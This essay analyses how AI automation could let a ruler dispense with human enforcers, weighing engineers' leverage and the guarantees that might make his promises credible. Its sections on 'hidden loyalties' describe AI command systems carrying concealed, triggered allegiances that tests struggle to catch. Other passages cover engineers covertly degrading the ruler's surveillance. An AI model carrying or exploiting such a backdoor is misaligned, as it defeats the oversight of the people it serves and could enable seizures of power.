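In March 2022 Marina Ovsyannikova, an editor at Russia's Channel One, ran onto the set of the evening news with a sign telling viewers not to believe propaganda. By 2024 Margarita Simonyan, the head of the Russian network RT, was saying that some of its presenters were AI-generated, and she was pleased that they needed no salary and wouldn't get arrested. A generated presenter can't stage a protest like Ovsyannikova's, but the person who operates the software that produces its words could make it read out her message.

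The political scientist Seva Gunitsky and the security technologist Bruce Schneier make the general argument in *The AI Autocrat* (*Foreign Affairs*, 1 October 2026). As Gunitsky explains it in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, AI systems need a small staff to build, maintain and retrain them, at least for the foreseeable future, and the work is too technical for a ruler to judge. A ruler who automates therefore replaces a large group of unreliable people with a much smaller group whom he understands less well. Gunitsky and Schneier call this group "digital praetorians", after the Roman guard that sold the empire.

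Rulers have often protected themselves from talented subordinates by appointing loyal but mediocre people. That works badly with engineers. If the head of government replaces the colonel with an untalented cousin, the brigade will probably still hold a road, but the same cousin couldn't retrain an AI model.

Engineers have no weapons, so two police officers can arrest an engineer at home and drive him to work. But the officers can't tell whether he is doing the work properly.

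### What engineers can keep from a ruler

When the mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin sent his men towards Moscow in 2023, Vladimir Putin depended on his security services to tell him what was happening. Gunitsky expects future rulers to learn of such threats through software that sorts intercepted messages, searches camera feeds and summarizes regional reports. The engineers who run it decide which threats to flag and how to present them. If they had made a deal with a challenger, they could let warnings arrive late or let the ruler's information get worse at a bad moment.

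Engineers are not known to have done this to a ruler, but much of the power in this scenario lies in ordinary technical choices. As Anastasopoulos and Lian explain, any system that predicts threats needs a threshold for raising an alarm. If the threshold is too low, the police harass innocent people and cause a backlash, and if it is too high, the system misses real threats.

Suppose a system rates 2,000 officers for disloyalty. At a low threshold it lists 120 names, 30 of them real plotters. At a higher threshold it lists 40 names, 20 of them plotters. An engineer could honestly recommend the higher threshold because half the people on the list would be guilty instead of a quarter, even though it would miss ten plotters the lower one catches. An engineer who wanted to protect one of those ten would give the ruler the same advice.

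A ruler who is used to honest mistakes would struggle to recognise a deliberate one. Police at a St Petersburg railway station detained a Russian rock musician after cameras misidentified him as a wanted Ukrainian, according to Antena 3's *Noua Moscovă*, which relays a New York Times report. They pulled his hair to check that it wasn't a wig, then let him go. Nobody suggests that an engineer arranged this error.

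The ruler could hire a second team of engineers to check the first. Gunitsky and Schneier may therefore exaggerate when they write that engineers could do all this without anyone in the palace noticing. But if the teams disagreed, he would still have to decide which to believe, and each would have a reason to accuse the other.

Frightening the engineers could make matters worse, because even people who aren't plotting anything can give a ruler a false picture to stay out of prison. Soldatov and Borogan report in *The Cost of Russian Paranoia* that Russian institutions and companies now withhold accurate data and avoid decisions because they fear the FSB, the main security service. Its hunt for spies and corrupt officials has reached many ministries, and the authorities have arrested people from the digital development ministry.

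### How Russia kept its programmers

The main evidence that rulers already value these skills comes from Russia. As IT specialists left the country after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the government gave tech workers deferments from conscription and subsidised mortgages, and exempted their firms from taxes. When Putin ordered a mobilisation seven months later, IT workers got waivers. Gunitsky argues that a regime gives these benefits to a whole profession because it can't know in advance which few engineers it will need, and can't train replacements quickly.

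That explanation is plausible, but the concessions are only weak evidence for it. In September 2022 the defence ministry also exempted some staff of banks, telecoms companies and major news organisations, so the government was evidently trying to keep the economy running as well. Most of the programmers who benefited probably had nothing to do with surveillance or weapons.

The deferments also made it harder to quit. A young programmer who was deferred because of his job could lose the deferment if he resigned, and might then have to join the army.

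A ruler has good reason to use such threats, because engineers with jobs waiting abroad are expensive to keep. An engineer might have the same pay and prospects as the colonel, except that a job abroad would give him a life worth 9 a year instead of 6. Refusing would then be worth 90 to him instead of 60. With a replacement risk of 0.3 a year and nothing afterwards, the ruler would have to pay him about 33 a year to make serving as good as refusing, compared with about 22 for the colonel. If the ruler closes the border and the engineer's best alternative falls to 6, the pay needed to keep him also falls to about 22.

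Russia has made leaving harder for people who receive call-up papers. Antena 3 describes Vlad, a 28-year-old photographer who received an electronic summons to a recruitment centre and learned from a government app that he couldn't leave the country. The same could happen to a programmer whose exemption ended.

### Soldiers, police and engineers compared

| | Soldiers | Police | Engineers |
|---|---|---|---|
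| Numbers needed | A few battalions to seize a capital, many more to hold a country | Many, in every town | Few to run a system, but from a large pool of talent |
| Ease of replacement | A deputy can take over a command the same day; machines do some front-line jobs | Other officers can fill in; software does some detective work, but not arrests | Hard to replace with other people; AI does a growing share of the work |
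| Ability to leave | Poor, since desertion is a crime | Can usually resign, but with few openings abroad | Good, unless the ruler closes the border |
| Ability to refuse unnoticed | Poor for a unit with orders to move, better for one that stands aside | Fair on patrol, worse under cameras | Good against a ruler, worse against other engineers |

The last row may matter most, because an enforcer who can refuse unnoticed doesn't have to guess what his colleagues will do. Engineers are also less exposed to the AI surveillance of officials that Nagawa warns about. They would maintain it, so they are more likely than most officials to know what it can't detect.

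Working slowly also benefits an engineer directly, because his work affects when he is replaced. If his risk of replacement is 0.3 a year and he gets nothing afterwards, a career worth 10 a year has a total value of about 27. If he and his colleagues can halve the risk by taking longer, that value rises to about 43. They can do this without objecting to anything the ruler does, by reporting, as engineers often do, that the project is harder than they thought.

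The ruler could offer a large bonus for finishing early, but an engineer who understands the commitment problem will want most of it in advance. Once he has it, he has less reason to hurry.

The colonel gains from these delays too, since they keep his brigade necessary. The engineers have less reason to help him in return. They may feel safer once no soldiers are left who could arrest them, provided they still control the machines.

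### Renting AI from foreign companies

Gunitsky adds that many of a regime's digital praetorians will work for foreign companies, because most autocracies can't build the most advanced AI themselves. The original article assumes they are the regime's own people. The UAE's flagship AI project, for example, is a giant data centre in Abu Dhabi that two American companies, OpenAI and Oracle, will operate. American law would apply to both companies.

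A ruler who rents AI depends on a foreign government as well as on engineers. Anthropic released an AI model called Fable on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government prohibited foreign nationals from using it (Schneier 2026, *Essays*). Anthropic couldn't distinguish foreigners from Americans, so it shut off access for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, according to Gunitsky. The head of government in the invented case needs the roads closed for only three days, so losing such a model for nearly three weeks would ruin his plan if he relied on it.

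Rulers have long hired foreign guards, such as the Byzantine emperors' Varangian Guard, because foreigners have no local following or family ties to rival factions. In 2011 Abu Dhabi's crown prince paid a company run by the American Erik Prince half a billion dollars to build a foreign battalion that could put down revolts. The Varangians had no other protector, but an American AI company answers to the most powerful state in the world. Gunitsky concludes that renting AI from a foreign company may make a palace coup less likely while giving a foreign patron more influence.

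Some rulers can avoid this problem. Global Voices' *How authoritarian states are building an international market for digital surveillance* (2026) points out that Chinese developers release language models that anyone can take and modify. If a ruler runs his own copy on his own computers, the developer can't withdraw it, but he then needs engineers at home to adapt it, and they might refuse. Authoritarian governments also buy surveillance technology from one another, so if American companies refuse to supply him, he might just buy it elsewhere.

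Foreign engineers also lack the colonel's selfish reason to refuse. A programmer in California who helps build a command network for a foreign ruler will not end up in that ruler's prison when the work is finished. He may refuse out of conscience, or because his government forbids the work, but the ruler's broken promises will harm other people.

### What engineers have done together

The clearest example of engineers using their power together comes from OpenAI. On 17 November 2023 its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Altman returned as chief executive within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

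Few groups of enforcers could organise so quickly. Each employee could see from the signatures how many others had joined, which largely solved the problem that stops the five colonels from acting together. The employees also had another employer ready to hire them and were in no danger of arrest, two advantages that an engineer in a closed country would lack.

OpenAI had given its board the power to dismiss the chief executive, but the staff used their leverage to defeat the board and bring him back. Many of them also stood to make money from a planned share sale that his dismissal had put at risk. Engineers with the power to stop a ruler could use it just as effectively to protect one who was making them rich.

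A letter such as *Pacing the Frontier*, from July 2026, can help people in the field find out who agrees with them. But signing it does not by itself stop any work, and a hostile ruler could use the signatures as a list of people to dismiss.

Sometimes a company refuses on its engineers' behalf. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in a January 2026 essay that governments should never use AI for mass surveillance of their own citizens. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, he thought fully autonomous weapons had legitimate uses in defending democracies, but worried that too few "fingers on the button" could let a handful of people operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. Anthropic had a contract with the US Department of Defense worth up to $200 million, and in 2026 the two fell into a dispute over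 autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance.

An engineer whose employer takes such a position doesn't have to risk his job by refusing alone. But the company's leaders can change the position, and a government that dislikes their conditions can look for another supplier. The company's refusal then stops the work only if other suppliers also refuse or can't do the work.

Engineers are powerful because there are so few of them, but this also makes them cheap to bribe. Paying 50 engineers $10 million each would cost a ruler $500 million a year, while paying 100,000 soldiers an extra $30,000 each would cost $3 billion. Engineers who expect to be among the fifty the ruler keeps have a selfish reason to help him replace the colonels with AI, and they lose that reason only if they expect AI to replace them too.

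### When AI does the engineers' work

AI companies are already automating part of their own engineers' work. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that its AI, Claude, "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development as of August, up from under 1 per cent in February. "Leads" refers to a category of work that Anthropic calls AL4, which people still supervise. Anthropic acknowledges that it used its own models to make the ratings.

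In the same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that does well-defined research tasks under human direction that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This too is a company's assessment of its own progress. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), people still had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks that took four to eight hours.

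Kirgis and colleagues (2026) ran a more independent test in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave AI agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents, which used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering, but the researchers who had written the papers rejected both results. When they repeated one of the tests with an OpenAI model, Kirgis and colleagues got similar results.

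Two papers are a tiny sample, and newer models may do better. The result is also less reassuring for a ruler's engineers than for scientists, because the agents managed the engineering but fell short as researchers, and a ruler who only wants to keep a camera network running may not need original research. He still needs someone to notice when the network is producing nonsense, which is closer to the judgement the agents seem to have lacked.

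Even if the companies' figures are right, the share of work done by AI is a poor measure of how much power engineers have. If AI leads a quarter of a project but people have to approve every important step, the project still stops when they walk out. Davidson and colleagues warn that AI workers could make strikes ineffective, and this would be true of engineers' strikes once the systems no longer needed human approval. Until then, automation could give a few engineers more power. If it cut a ruler's engineering staff from fifty to five, each of the five would be harder to do without, though the other forty-five would no longer have any work to withhold.

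Those five would probably be among the last human enforcers the ruler needed. They would have more time than the colonel, but, like the pilots in the earlier example, they couldn't count on the ruler's concern for his reputation. If they see this, they have a reason to make sure that some of the work is still done by people, or at least by themselves.

### Hidden loyalties

A ruler may also fear that his engineers have already given his AI systems hidden loyalties, which are concealed dispositions to serve someone other than their apparent master. Davidson and colleagues warn that such loyalties could be hard to detect. A ruler could also use hidden loyalties himself to seize power.

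A hidden loyalty in a command network could be worse for a ruler than a disloyal colonel, because it could affect every machine at once, while a colonel commands only one brigade. Years of reliable operation wouldn't rule it out, because the system might work perfectly until the one occasion the loyalty was designed for.

Importing the system doesn't solve the problem. Global Voices notes that Chinese language models, which foreign governments can adopt, come with the Communist Party's censorship built in, so users can't get an answer about the Tiananmen Square protests. That censorship is easy to discover, but a ruler who adopted a foreign model would have to wonder what else its developers had put into it.

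A ruler will hesitate to harm the engineers who understand his machines if he suspects that the machines might then fail or turn on him. This gives some protection even to those who have hidden nothing in the machines. Engineers can ask for more money, and perhaps for a say in who gets access to the system.

The same fear gives the ruler a reason to watch his engineers, cut them off from other people and stop them from leaving the country. It also gives him a reason to replace them as soon as someone else can inspect their work. Severus spared the engineer Priscus for his skills, but a ruler would no longer have that reason to spare an engineer once a machine had the same skills.

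Testing the system might not save an honest engineer. Suppose the ruler thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that his network contains a hidden loyalty. His test catches 80 per cent of hidden loyalties but wrongly flags 10 per cent of clean systems. If the network passes, his estimate falls to about 1 per cent, which may still be too high for someone whose life depends on it. If it fails, his estimate rises only to about 30 per cent, so the engineers are probably innocent.

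A cautious ruler might imprison them anyway. If he ran the test when he replaced them and punished every team whose system failed, an honest team would have a 10 per cent chance of prison, slightly more than it took to make the colonel refuse.

Someone also has to run the test. If the ruler uses other engineers, he has to trust them instead. If he uses an AI system, he has to trust whoever trained it, and they may be the people he is trying to check.

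So the ruler and the engineers distrust each other. He can't credibly promise to leave them alone, and they can't prove that they have left nothing hidden in his machines. An engineer therefore can't safely take the pay and leave later, as the colonel could if he timed it well. The colonel loses his influence over his brigade when he resigns and somebody else takes it over, but the system an engineer built stays in use after he leaves, and the ruler may go on suspecting him for as long as it does.

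## Which guarantees could make the ruler's promise believable

Suppose the colonel turns down the offer because he doesn't believe it, and the messenger comes back with a guarantee. The ruler will pay in advance, let a council of officers decide how to treat retired commanders, ask a foreign government to back the promise, or build the promise into the machines. The colonel can test each guarantee by asking who, once machines have replaced him, could punish the ruler for breaking his word, what they could do to the ruler, and whether they would do it.

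A ruler who can easily afford the enforcers' pensions is more likely to pay them, but his wealth gives nobody the power to make him pay. His concern for his reputation doesn't guarantee payment either if he will never need to recruit another human.

### Money in advance

If the ruler pays the colonel in advance, nobody has to enforce the payment later. With a replacement risk of 0.3 and nothing paid after he is replaced, serving was worth 27 to the colonel and refusing was worth 60. He would therefore need 33 on the first day, or a little over three years' pay. A head of government could probably afford that much for two or three colonels.

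The ruler couldn't pay everyone in advance. At 5 per cent interest, a fund that will pay someone $60,000 a year for thirty years needs about $920,000 today. For 500,000 soldiers and police, that comes to $460 billion, nearly half a year's output for the trillion-dollar economy used earlier. The same pensions become cheap only after the machines have made the country rich. So advance payment suits a ruler who needs a few commanders to act and the rest to stand aside.

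The colonel must then be able to keep the money. If he buys land at home, his title to it depends on courts and tax laws that the ruler controls. In November 2017 the Saudi authorities held princes, ministers and businessmen in a Riyadh hotel, and released most of them after they agreed to hand over property. The government said the property was worth more than $100 billion in total, and nobody inside the country could have punished it for taking too much.

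Money abroad is somewhat safer, because foreign banks and judges don't answer to the ruler. In the earlier calculation, the colonel gained by serving if the rest of his life after replacement was worth more than about 45. Suppose he has enough money to support a life worth 60. If he keeps it at home, and there is an even chance that the ruler will seize it and leave him with nothing, his prospects are worth 30, so he should refuse. If he keeps it abroad, and the chance of losing it is one in five, his prospects are worth 48, so he should serve.

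But the ruler can still hold the colonel, or his children, until he signs the money over. Foreign governments can take it too. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze the property of many rich Russians close to Vladimir Putin. A legislator could persuade foreign governments to announce, before any crisis, that they will freeze the assets of anyone who helps close a parliament.

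### Generals who retired rich

The best-known case of a ruler buying out his commanders comes from China. In 960 the palace army dressed its commander, Zhao Kuangyin, in a yellow robe that only an emperor could wear. He founded the Song dynasty, and historians call him Song Taizu.

According to the traditional story, in 961 Taizu invited Shi Shouxin and other generals to drink with him and told them he couldn't sleep. They insisted nobody would challenge him. He asked what they would do if their own men threw a yellow robe over their shoulders. Then he suggested they give up their commands, buy good land and houses, enjoy wine and dancing, and marry their children into his family. The next day they all resigned, claiming to be ill.

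Later writers may have invented the party. The fullest account dates from about a century later, and the court was in mourning for Taizu's mother that summer, so a drinking party would have been improper. The evidence for the outcome is better. Several generals lost their palace commands around that time, and Taizu treated them well. Shi grew very rich and outlived him by eight years, and two of Taizu's daughters married generals' sons.

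The retired generals could have done little if Taizu had cheated them. But he still had several kingdoms to conquer, and the generals he needed for those wars could see how he treated the retired ones. If machines replaced the colonel, their service would not depend on how the ruler treated the colonel in retirement.

The marriages would still give a ruler with machines some reason to keep his promise, because ruining the colonel would also hurt the ruler's daughter. But they are not reliable protection. Two of Saddam Hussein's sons-in-law fled to Jordan in 1995 and came home the next year after he promised to pardon them, and gunmen killed them within days.

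### The officers at Newburgh

American officers faced a version of the colonel's problem in 1783, at an army camp in Newburgh, New York. Three years earlier, Congress had promised them half pay for life after the war of independence. But Congress had no power to tax, and it already owed many of them months of wages. With peace close, the officers feared Congress would send them home with nothing.

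In March, Major John Armstrong wrote an anonymous letter that went round the camp. He urged the officers to keep their weapons if peace came and, if the war went on, to withdraw into the wilderness and leave Congress undefended. George Washington called a meeting and argued against this. He took out a pair of spectacles, which few of the men had seen him wear, and remarked that he had gone grey in their service and was now going blind. The officers voted to trust Congress.

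A week later, Congress replaced the half pay for life with five years' full pay. At the colonel's discount factor of 0.9, that was a fair exchange, because half a salary for ever is worth five years' salary now. But Congress couldn't pay in cash, so it issued interest-bearing certificates, and most of the army went home in June. At their lowest, the certificates sold for about an eighth of their face value. An officer who sold at that price got seven and a half months' pay instead of five years'.

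The new Constitution gave Congress the power to tax, and in 1790 Congress passed a law honouring the certificates at close to face value. By then speculators had bought many of them, so they collected the money. In 1828 Congress granted the surviving officers full pay for life.

The officers gave up their best means of pressure when they went home, and payment then depended largely on other people's interests. The new government wanted to borrow again, so it had to satisfy its lenders, who included the speculators. A ruler with a rich automated economy might never need a loan. The officers also remained citizens of a country with elections, where veterans could keep asking for their money for 45 years.

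An elected government that plans to automate its own forces could put pension money into an independent fund before it dismisses anyone. Its soldiers would then have less reason to rebel the way soldiers do in Acemoglu and colleagues' model.

### A court that can remove the ruler

The head of government has also offered the colonel a seat on the council that runs defence. Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, explains how a council could make a ruler keep his promises. In his mathematical model, a ruler collects an income from an island. Challengers arrive at random, and he needs captains to help him defeat them, but he can govern without the captains between battles. A leader with n captains beats a rival with m captains with probability:

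nˢ / (nˢ + mˢ)

The number s measures how much it helps to have the larger force.

In Myerson's numerical example, the ruler's income is 90 a year, a challenger arrives about once every five years, and everyone discounts the future at 5 per cent a year. Both sides bring 30 captains, so each has an even chance of winning. A battle costs each captain 5, so he will fight only if his position after a victory is worth at least 10. That requires a wage of 2.5 a year. The ruler therefore pays his 30 captains 75 a year and keeps 15.

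If he goes on paying them, his own position is worth:

15 ÷ (0.05 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 100

The 0.2 is the yearly rate at which challengers arrive, and he loses to half of them. Suppose instead that he stops paying, and the captains respond by staying at home when the next challenger comes. He will lose that battle, but until then he keeps the whole income:

90 ÷ (0.05 + 0.2) = 360

So he cheats. The captains can work this out before they join him, and none of them does.

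The ruler can make his promise believable by giving his captains a court, where they meet regularly and learn how he treats each of them. If even one captain is missing, the others can tell that something is wrong. If they would all turn on him at once for cheating any one of them, he gains nothing by cheating. An ambitious leader therefore benefits from giving his supporters the power to remove him, because without it he can't recruit enough of them to win.

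Myerson treats rulers such as Stalin, who terrorised their own courtiers, as exceptions that arise when early supporters misjudge their leader. The colonel could make the same mistake, so this explanation offers little reassurance.

The court works only because the captains can hurt the ruler. The last row of this table adds machines to the example, assuming they defeat every challenger and cost nothing to run.

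| What the captains can do if he cheats | Value to him of paying them | Value to him of cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Remove him at once | 100 | 0 |
| Stay at home when the next challenger comes | 100 | 360 |
| Nothing that matters | 300 | 1,800 |

The court would probably fail well before the machines were that good. Suppose the captains try to remove the ruler when he cheats, but his machines sometimes save him, and he then collects the full income until the next challenger arrives. With the same numbers, he keeps his promise only if the captains' chance of removing him is above about 72 per cent. If he owned enough machines to lower that chance from 90 to 70 per cent, he could stop paying the captains, even though a revolt would still be more likely than not to remove him.

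Myerson also shows that such a council has to oversee the leader's recruiting, because a leader who can always recruit new supporters freely has no reason to pay the old ones. In the colonel's case the new recruits are robots, so a council that sets pensions but has no say over buying or commanding robots could not protect him for long.

The colonel's fellow council members might not protect him either. Myerson calculates that if the captains shared the income equally and faced rivals with 30 captains, they would do best with only 22 members. The council could therefore want the colonel gone before the ruler did.

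### Institutions that need a threat behind them

Evidence from real dictatorships supports this. Boix and Svolik (2013), in *The foundations of limited authoritarian government*, argue that parties, legislatures and advisory councils help dictatorships survive by making it easier for a dictator to share power with his allies. A dictator does much of his business in secret, but regular meetings let his allies check whether they are getting what he promised. A council like that might have exposed the lie that turned the guard against Pertinax.

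Boix and Svolik argue that sharing power succeeds only when the ruler's allies can credibly threaten to rebel. If the allies lose that ability, the institutions for sharing power stop working or break down. These institutions might still hold meetings, but the ruler could ignore what the members said.

Automation would remove the council's threat to the ruler without anyone abolishing the council. Its members would command brigades in the first year but no troops by the seventh, even if they kept their titles, cars and right to speak. The colonel might not notice the change, because the ruler has no reason to overrule the council until he wants something it opposes.

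A ruling party offers a different kind of protection. *Credible Power Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule* points out that courts and legislatures tend to serve whoever appoints them, so they can't easily restrain a dictator. He can make his promises more believable by letting a party decide who gets government posts, which gives ambitious people a reason to invest in the party instead of plotting against him. This works as long as the posts carry power. If machines did most of the state's work and obeyed the ruler directly, controlling the posts would give the party no hold over him.

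### Outsiders who promise to punish a breach

A foreign government could guarantee the ruler's promise, because it would still have its army after the colonel lost his brigade. Such a third-party guarantee is an outsider's commitment to punish whoever breaks an agreement. The best evidence about these guarantees comes from research on civil wars, because rebels who make peace usually have to disarm and then depend on an enemy's promise.

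In *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement*, Walter (1997) studied 41 civil wars that ended between 1940 and 1990. The two sides held serious talks in 17 of them, and eight ended in a settlement that lasted at least five years. An outside power had guaranteed six of those eight settlements. Only two of the 35 wars without a guarantee ended in a lasting settlement. These were in Colombia and Yemen, where the two sides had no organised armies of their own to disband.

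Peace talks often failed over security after the two sides had agreed on politics. Robert Mugabe, who led one of the rebel movements in white-ruled Rhodesia, said he would rather control the army and let his opponent have every seat in parliament than the reverse. The rebels accepted the 1979 settlement only after Britain agreed to send 1,200 Commonwealth troops and station them where the fighters assembled. Many white settlers kept their British citizenship, so they could leave if the new government turned on them.

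Outsiders may choose to guarantee settlements that would have lasted anyway. Walter checked for this by looking only at the 17 wars in which the sides held talks, and guarantees were still associated with success. In Uganda in 1985, the two sides agreed on how to share power and form a joint army, but Britain and Canada then declined to join a peacekeeping force, and nobody carried out the agreement.

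But the perfect record of guarantees depends partly on how one counts them. In Chad in 1979, three African countries promised a force that didn't arrive on time, and the settlement collapsed. Walter counts no failed guarantees, and so evidently classes this as a war without a guarantee. The colonel can't rule out failed guarantees this way, because he has to decide while the guarantee is still only a promise. In January 1973 Richard Nixon privately assured South Vietnam's president that the United States would respond with full force if North Vietnam broke the peace agreement. Congress cut off the money for military action that summer, and when North Vietnam conquered the South in 1975, the United States did not fight.

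Five years is also a short test for someone who wants protection for life. The 1972 settlement in Sudan lasted eleven years. Haile Selassie, the Ethiopian emperor who had guaranteed the rebels' safety, lost his throne in 1974. In 1983 Sudan's president abolished the south's self-government, and the war began again. Walter counts the Lebanese settlement of 1976 as a success, although historians usually date that civil war from 1975 to 1990.

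Later work has questioned how much force a guarantee needs. The 1997 article concludes that peacekeeping helps to end a war only if it is backed by a promise to use force. *Committing to Peace*, Walter's later book, calls third-party "enforcement or verification" critical, which seems to leave room for outsiders who only check that both sides comply. *Liberal Social Reconstruction and the Resolution of Civil Wars in Central America* examines whether guarantees need to involve force at all. In El Salvador the rebels disarmed in 1992 under United Nations observers and police, with no foreign army ready to fight for them, and the peace held.

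Research on peacekeeping gives mixed results too. Fortna, in *Does peacekeeping work*, describes one study that found strong evidence for missions that also rebuild economies, reform institutions and oversee elections, weaker evidence for missions that enforce peace with military force, and no effect from traditional peacekeeping. Dwyer (2017), in *Window for Peace*, found no systematic study of how outside powers come to offer guarantees.

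### Whether anyone would guarantee the colonel's pension

Walter sets three conditions for a believable guarantor. It must have its own reasons to keep the promise, have enough force to punish either side, and show its resolve, for example by stationing troops in the country. A foreign power would struggle to meet these conditions in the colonel's case. It would gain little by fighting for a retired officer who had helped to close a parliament, and might prefer to trade with the ruler. It would need enough force to defeat an automated army. And a ruler who had just replaced his own soldiers would be unlikely to let foreign ones in.

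The guarantee would also have to last much longer than one made after a civil war. Outside troops are then needed mainly until a new government and a new army exist, because members of both sides can serve in that army and watch each other. Replacement by machines disarms only the enforcers, and does so permanently, so the guarantor would have to keep protecting them for the rest of their lives.

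Asylum requires much less of a foreign government, which only has to let the colonel in. If he could reach a safe country before his replacement and live there almost as well as he would have at home, his discard value might be 50, enough to make serving worthwhile. But the host can later revoke asylum. Charles Taylor, Liberia's president, gave up power in 2003 in return for asylum in Nigeria. Three years later Nigeria handed him over at the request of Liberia's new president, and an international court sentenced him to 50 years in prison for crimes in Sierra Leone.

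Foreign governments could instead offer asylum to officers who refuse. When the colonel was deciding whether the other colonels would join him, a failed refusal was worth −20 because the ruler would punish him. If he and his family could escape to a life worth 40, refusing would be better than serving even if he expected to fail, so he would no longer have to guess what the others would do. The offer helps only if officers know about it in advance and have a way to leave on the day they refuse.

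### Promises built into the machines

The machines are the one force certain to be powerful after the colonel's replacement. If they would punish a breach of the ruler's promise, the colonel wouldn't need a brigade, a council or a foreign army to enforce it. Designers could make the robots move only when several people agree. Or they could train the AI to enforce a charter, which might say that nobody may stop a retired commander's pension or arrest him without a trial.

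In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman give reasons to think such commitments could last. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. Human institutions change partly because their members die and their successors understand the rules differently. An AI system's goals are digital information, which computers can copy exactly, store in many places and check for errors. If a system's goals began to drift, other systems could compare it with the stored original and restore it. They could also consult the original when a new case made the rules unclear, instead of arguing over an old text.

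Finnveden and colleagues conclude that AGI-run institutions could pursue almost any goal for millions of years, if most of the world's economic and military powers set them up and gave them the means to defend themselves. They assume that people have learned to build AGI that reliably does what they intend. The colonel needs protection for only about forty years. A charter that outlived the ruler would also protect the colonel from the ruler's successor, which the other guarantees don't do well.

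Requiring several people to give an order jointly doesn't take AGI. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to split a secret key among several people. To require three of five people, the method hides the key in a curve that can be worked out from any three of its points, and gives each person one point. Any three people can then combine their points to find the key, while two learn nothing about it.

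The colonel would still have to worry about who held the parts. Suppose the ruler has one, four retired colonels have the others, and any three parts are enough to command the machines. The ruler then needs only two of the colonels. If each has a 30 per cent chance of giving in to bribes or threats over ten years, independently of the others, there is about a 35 per cent chance that at least two will. If the machines required all five parts, the chance that all four colonels gave in would be under 1 per cent, but one colonel could leave the country undefended by dying or refusing to cooperate. A better rule might let any three people give ordinary orders but require the colonel's own part for any order to arrest him, although the ruler could still send men to force him to hand it over.

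Checking the machines would be harder than sharing out the keys. The charter could be a sham that hides their loyalty to the ruler. Suppose the colonel thinks there is an even chance of that, and the machines are tested as accurately as in the engineers' example, where the test caught 80 per cent of hidden loyalties. If the system passes, he should still put the chance of a sham at about 18 per cent. If a sham means prison or death, he should refuse at half that risk. The test would have to catch about 91 per cent of shams before a pass was good enough for him, and he would have to trust whoever ran it.

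A charter that was genuine when tested might not stay that way. Engineers will need to retrain the system to correct mistakes and meet new threats, and anyone who can retrain it can remove the colonel's protection. If nobody can retrain it, the country has to live with any errors in the first version. The ruler might also leave the old machines alone and buy new ones with no charter. To prevent that, the old machines would have to police him, inspecting his factories and stopping him from building a rival force.

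The head of government wants the roads closed now, so the colonel also has to decide about six years before the machines that would enforce the charter exist. The head of government can only promise to build the guarantee later, and that promise is no easier to believe than the promise of a pension.

### What a real guarantee takes from the ruler

Every guarantee that passes the colonel's test leaves someone else with power over the ruler. Meng argues in *Accessing the State* that institutions constrain dictators only when they give other elites access to the state, which makes those elites potential challengers. A seat on the defence council protects the colonel if it comes with control of troops, money or machines, but that control also gives the ruler reason to fear him.

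People can use such power against a ruler even when he has kept his word. Paine, who models power-sharing in authoritarian regimes, calls this a "threat-enhancing effect" and finds that sharing power does not clearly solve the commitment problem. In the earlier example based on Myerson's model, the captains needed about a 72 per cent chance of removing the ruler to keep him honest. In the calculation based on Acemoglu and colleagues' model, a coup became better than a secure pension once its chance of success passed about 47 per cent if failure went unpunished, or about 89 per cent if failure meant prison or death. The models differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a ruler could safely give his officers enough power to protect themselves only if they also had a great deal to lose from a failed coup.

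A would-be autocrat might accept this bargain if he has no other way to win, as Myerson's leaders do. He would then have good reason to escape it later, by building a second set of machines or bribing the people who hold the keys. If he could never escape, he would be sharing power permanently, and he might decide that the takeover wasn't worth the risk. So if he readily offers the colonel a guarantee, the colonel has reason to suspect that he plans to get out of it.

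The legislator, by contrast, worries that a guarantee might work. Suppose the machines will always pay five named colonels and never harm them or their families, but otherwise obey the ruler. The colonels' discard value rises to 60, serving becomes worth 71, and they close the roads. Nobody else has gained any protection, and the people most able to stop the ruler no longer have a selfish reason to try. Myerson notes that a court may not care if its leader cheats people its members see as outsiders. The five colonels could hold the ruler to his promises to them while he did as he liked to everyone else.

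A charter could instead protect every citizen. The machines would not arrest anyone without a lawful warrant, and courts and an elected legislature would control any change to the machines' instructions. The colonel would be as safe as under the narrow charter, but the ruler would gain much less by dissolving the legislature, because he couldn't use the machines to govern without it.

Legislators could therefore ban exemptions for named people or ranks in military AI, and require inspectors to look for them. They could also refuse in advance to recognise any pardon that a usurper gives his helpers, although this would discourage an officer only if he thought the usurper might fall. The colonel could compare the new guarantee with the protection he already has. If the elected government dismisses him unfairly today, he can go to a court, a newspaper or a legislator, and none of them needs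 the head of government's permission to act.
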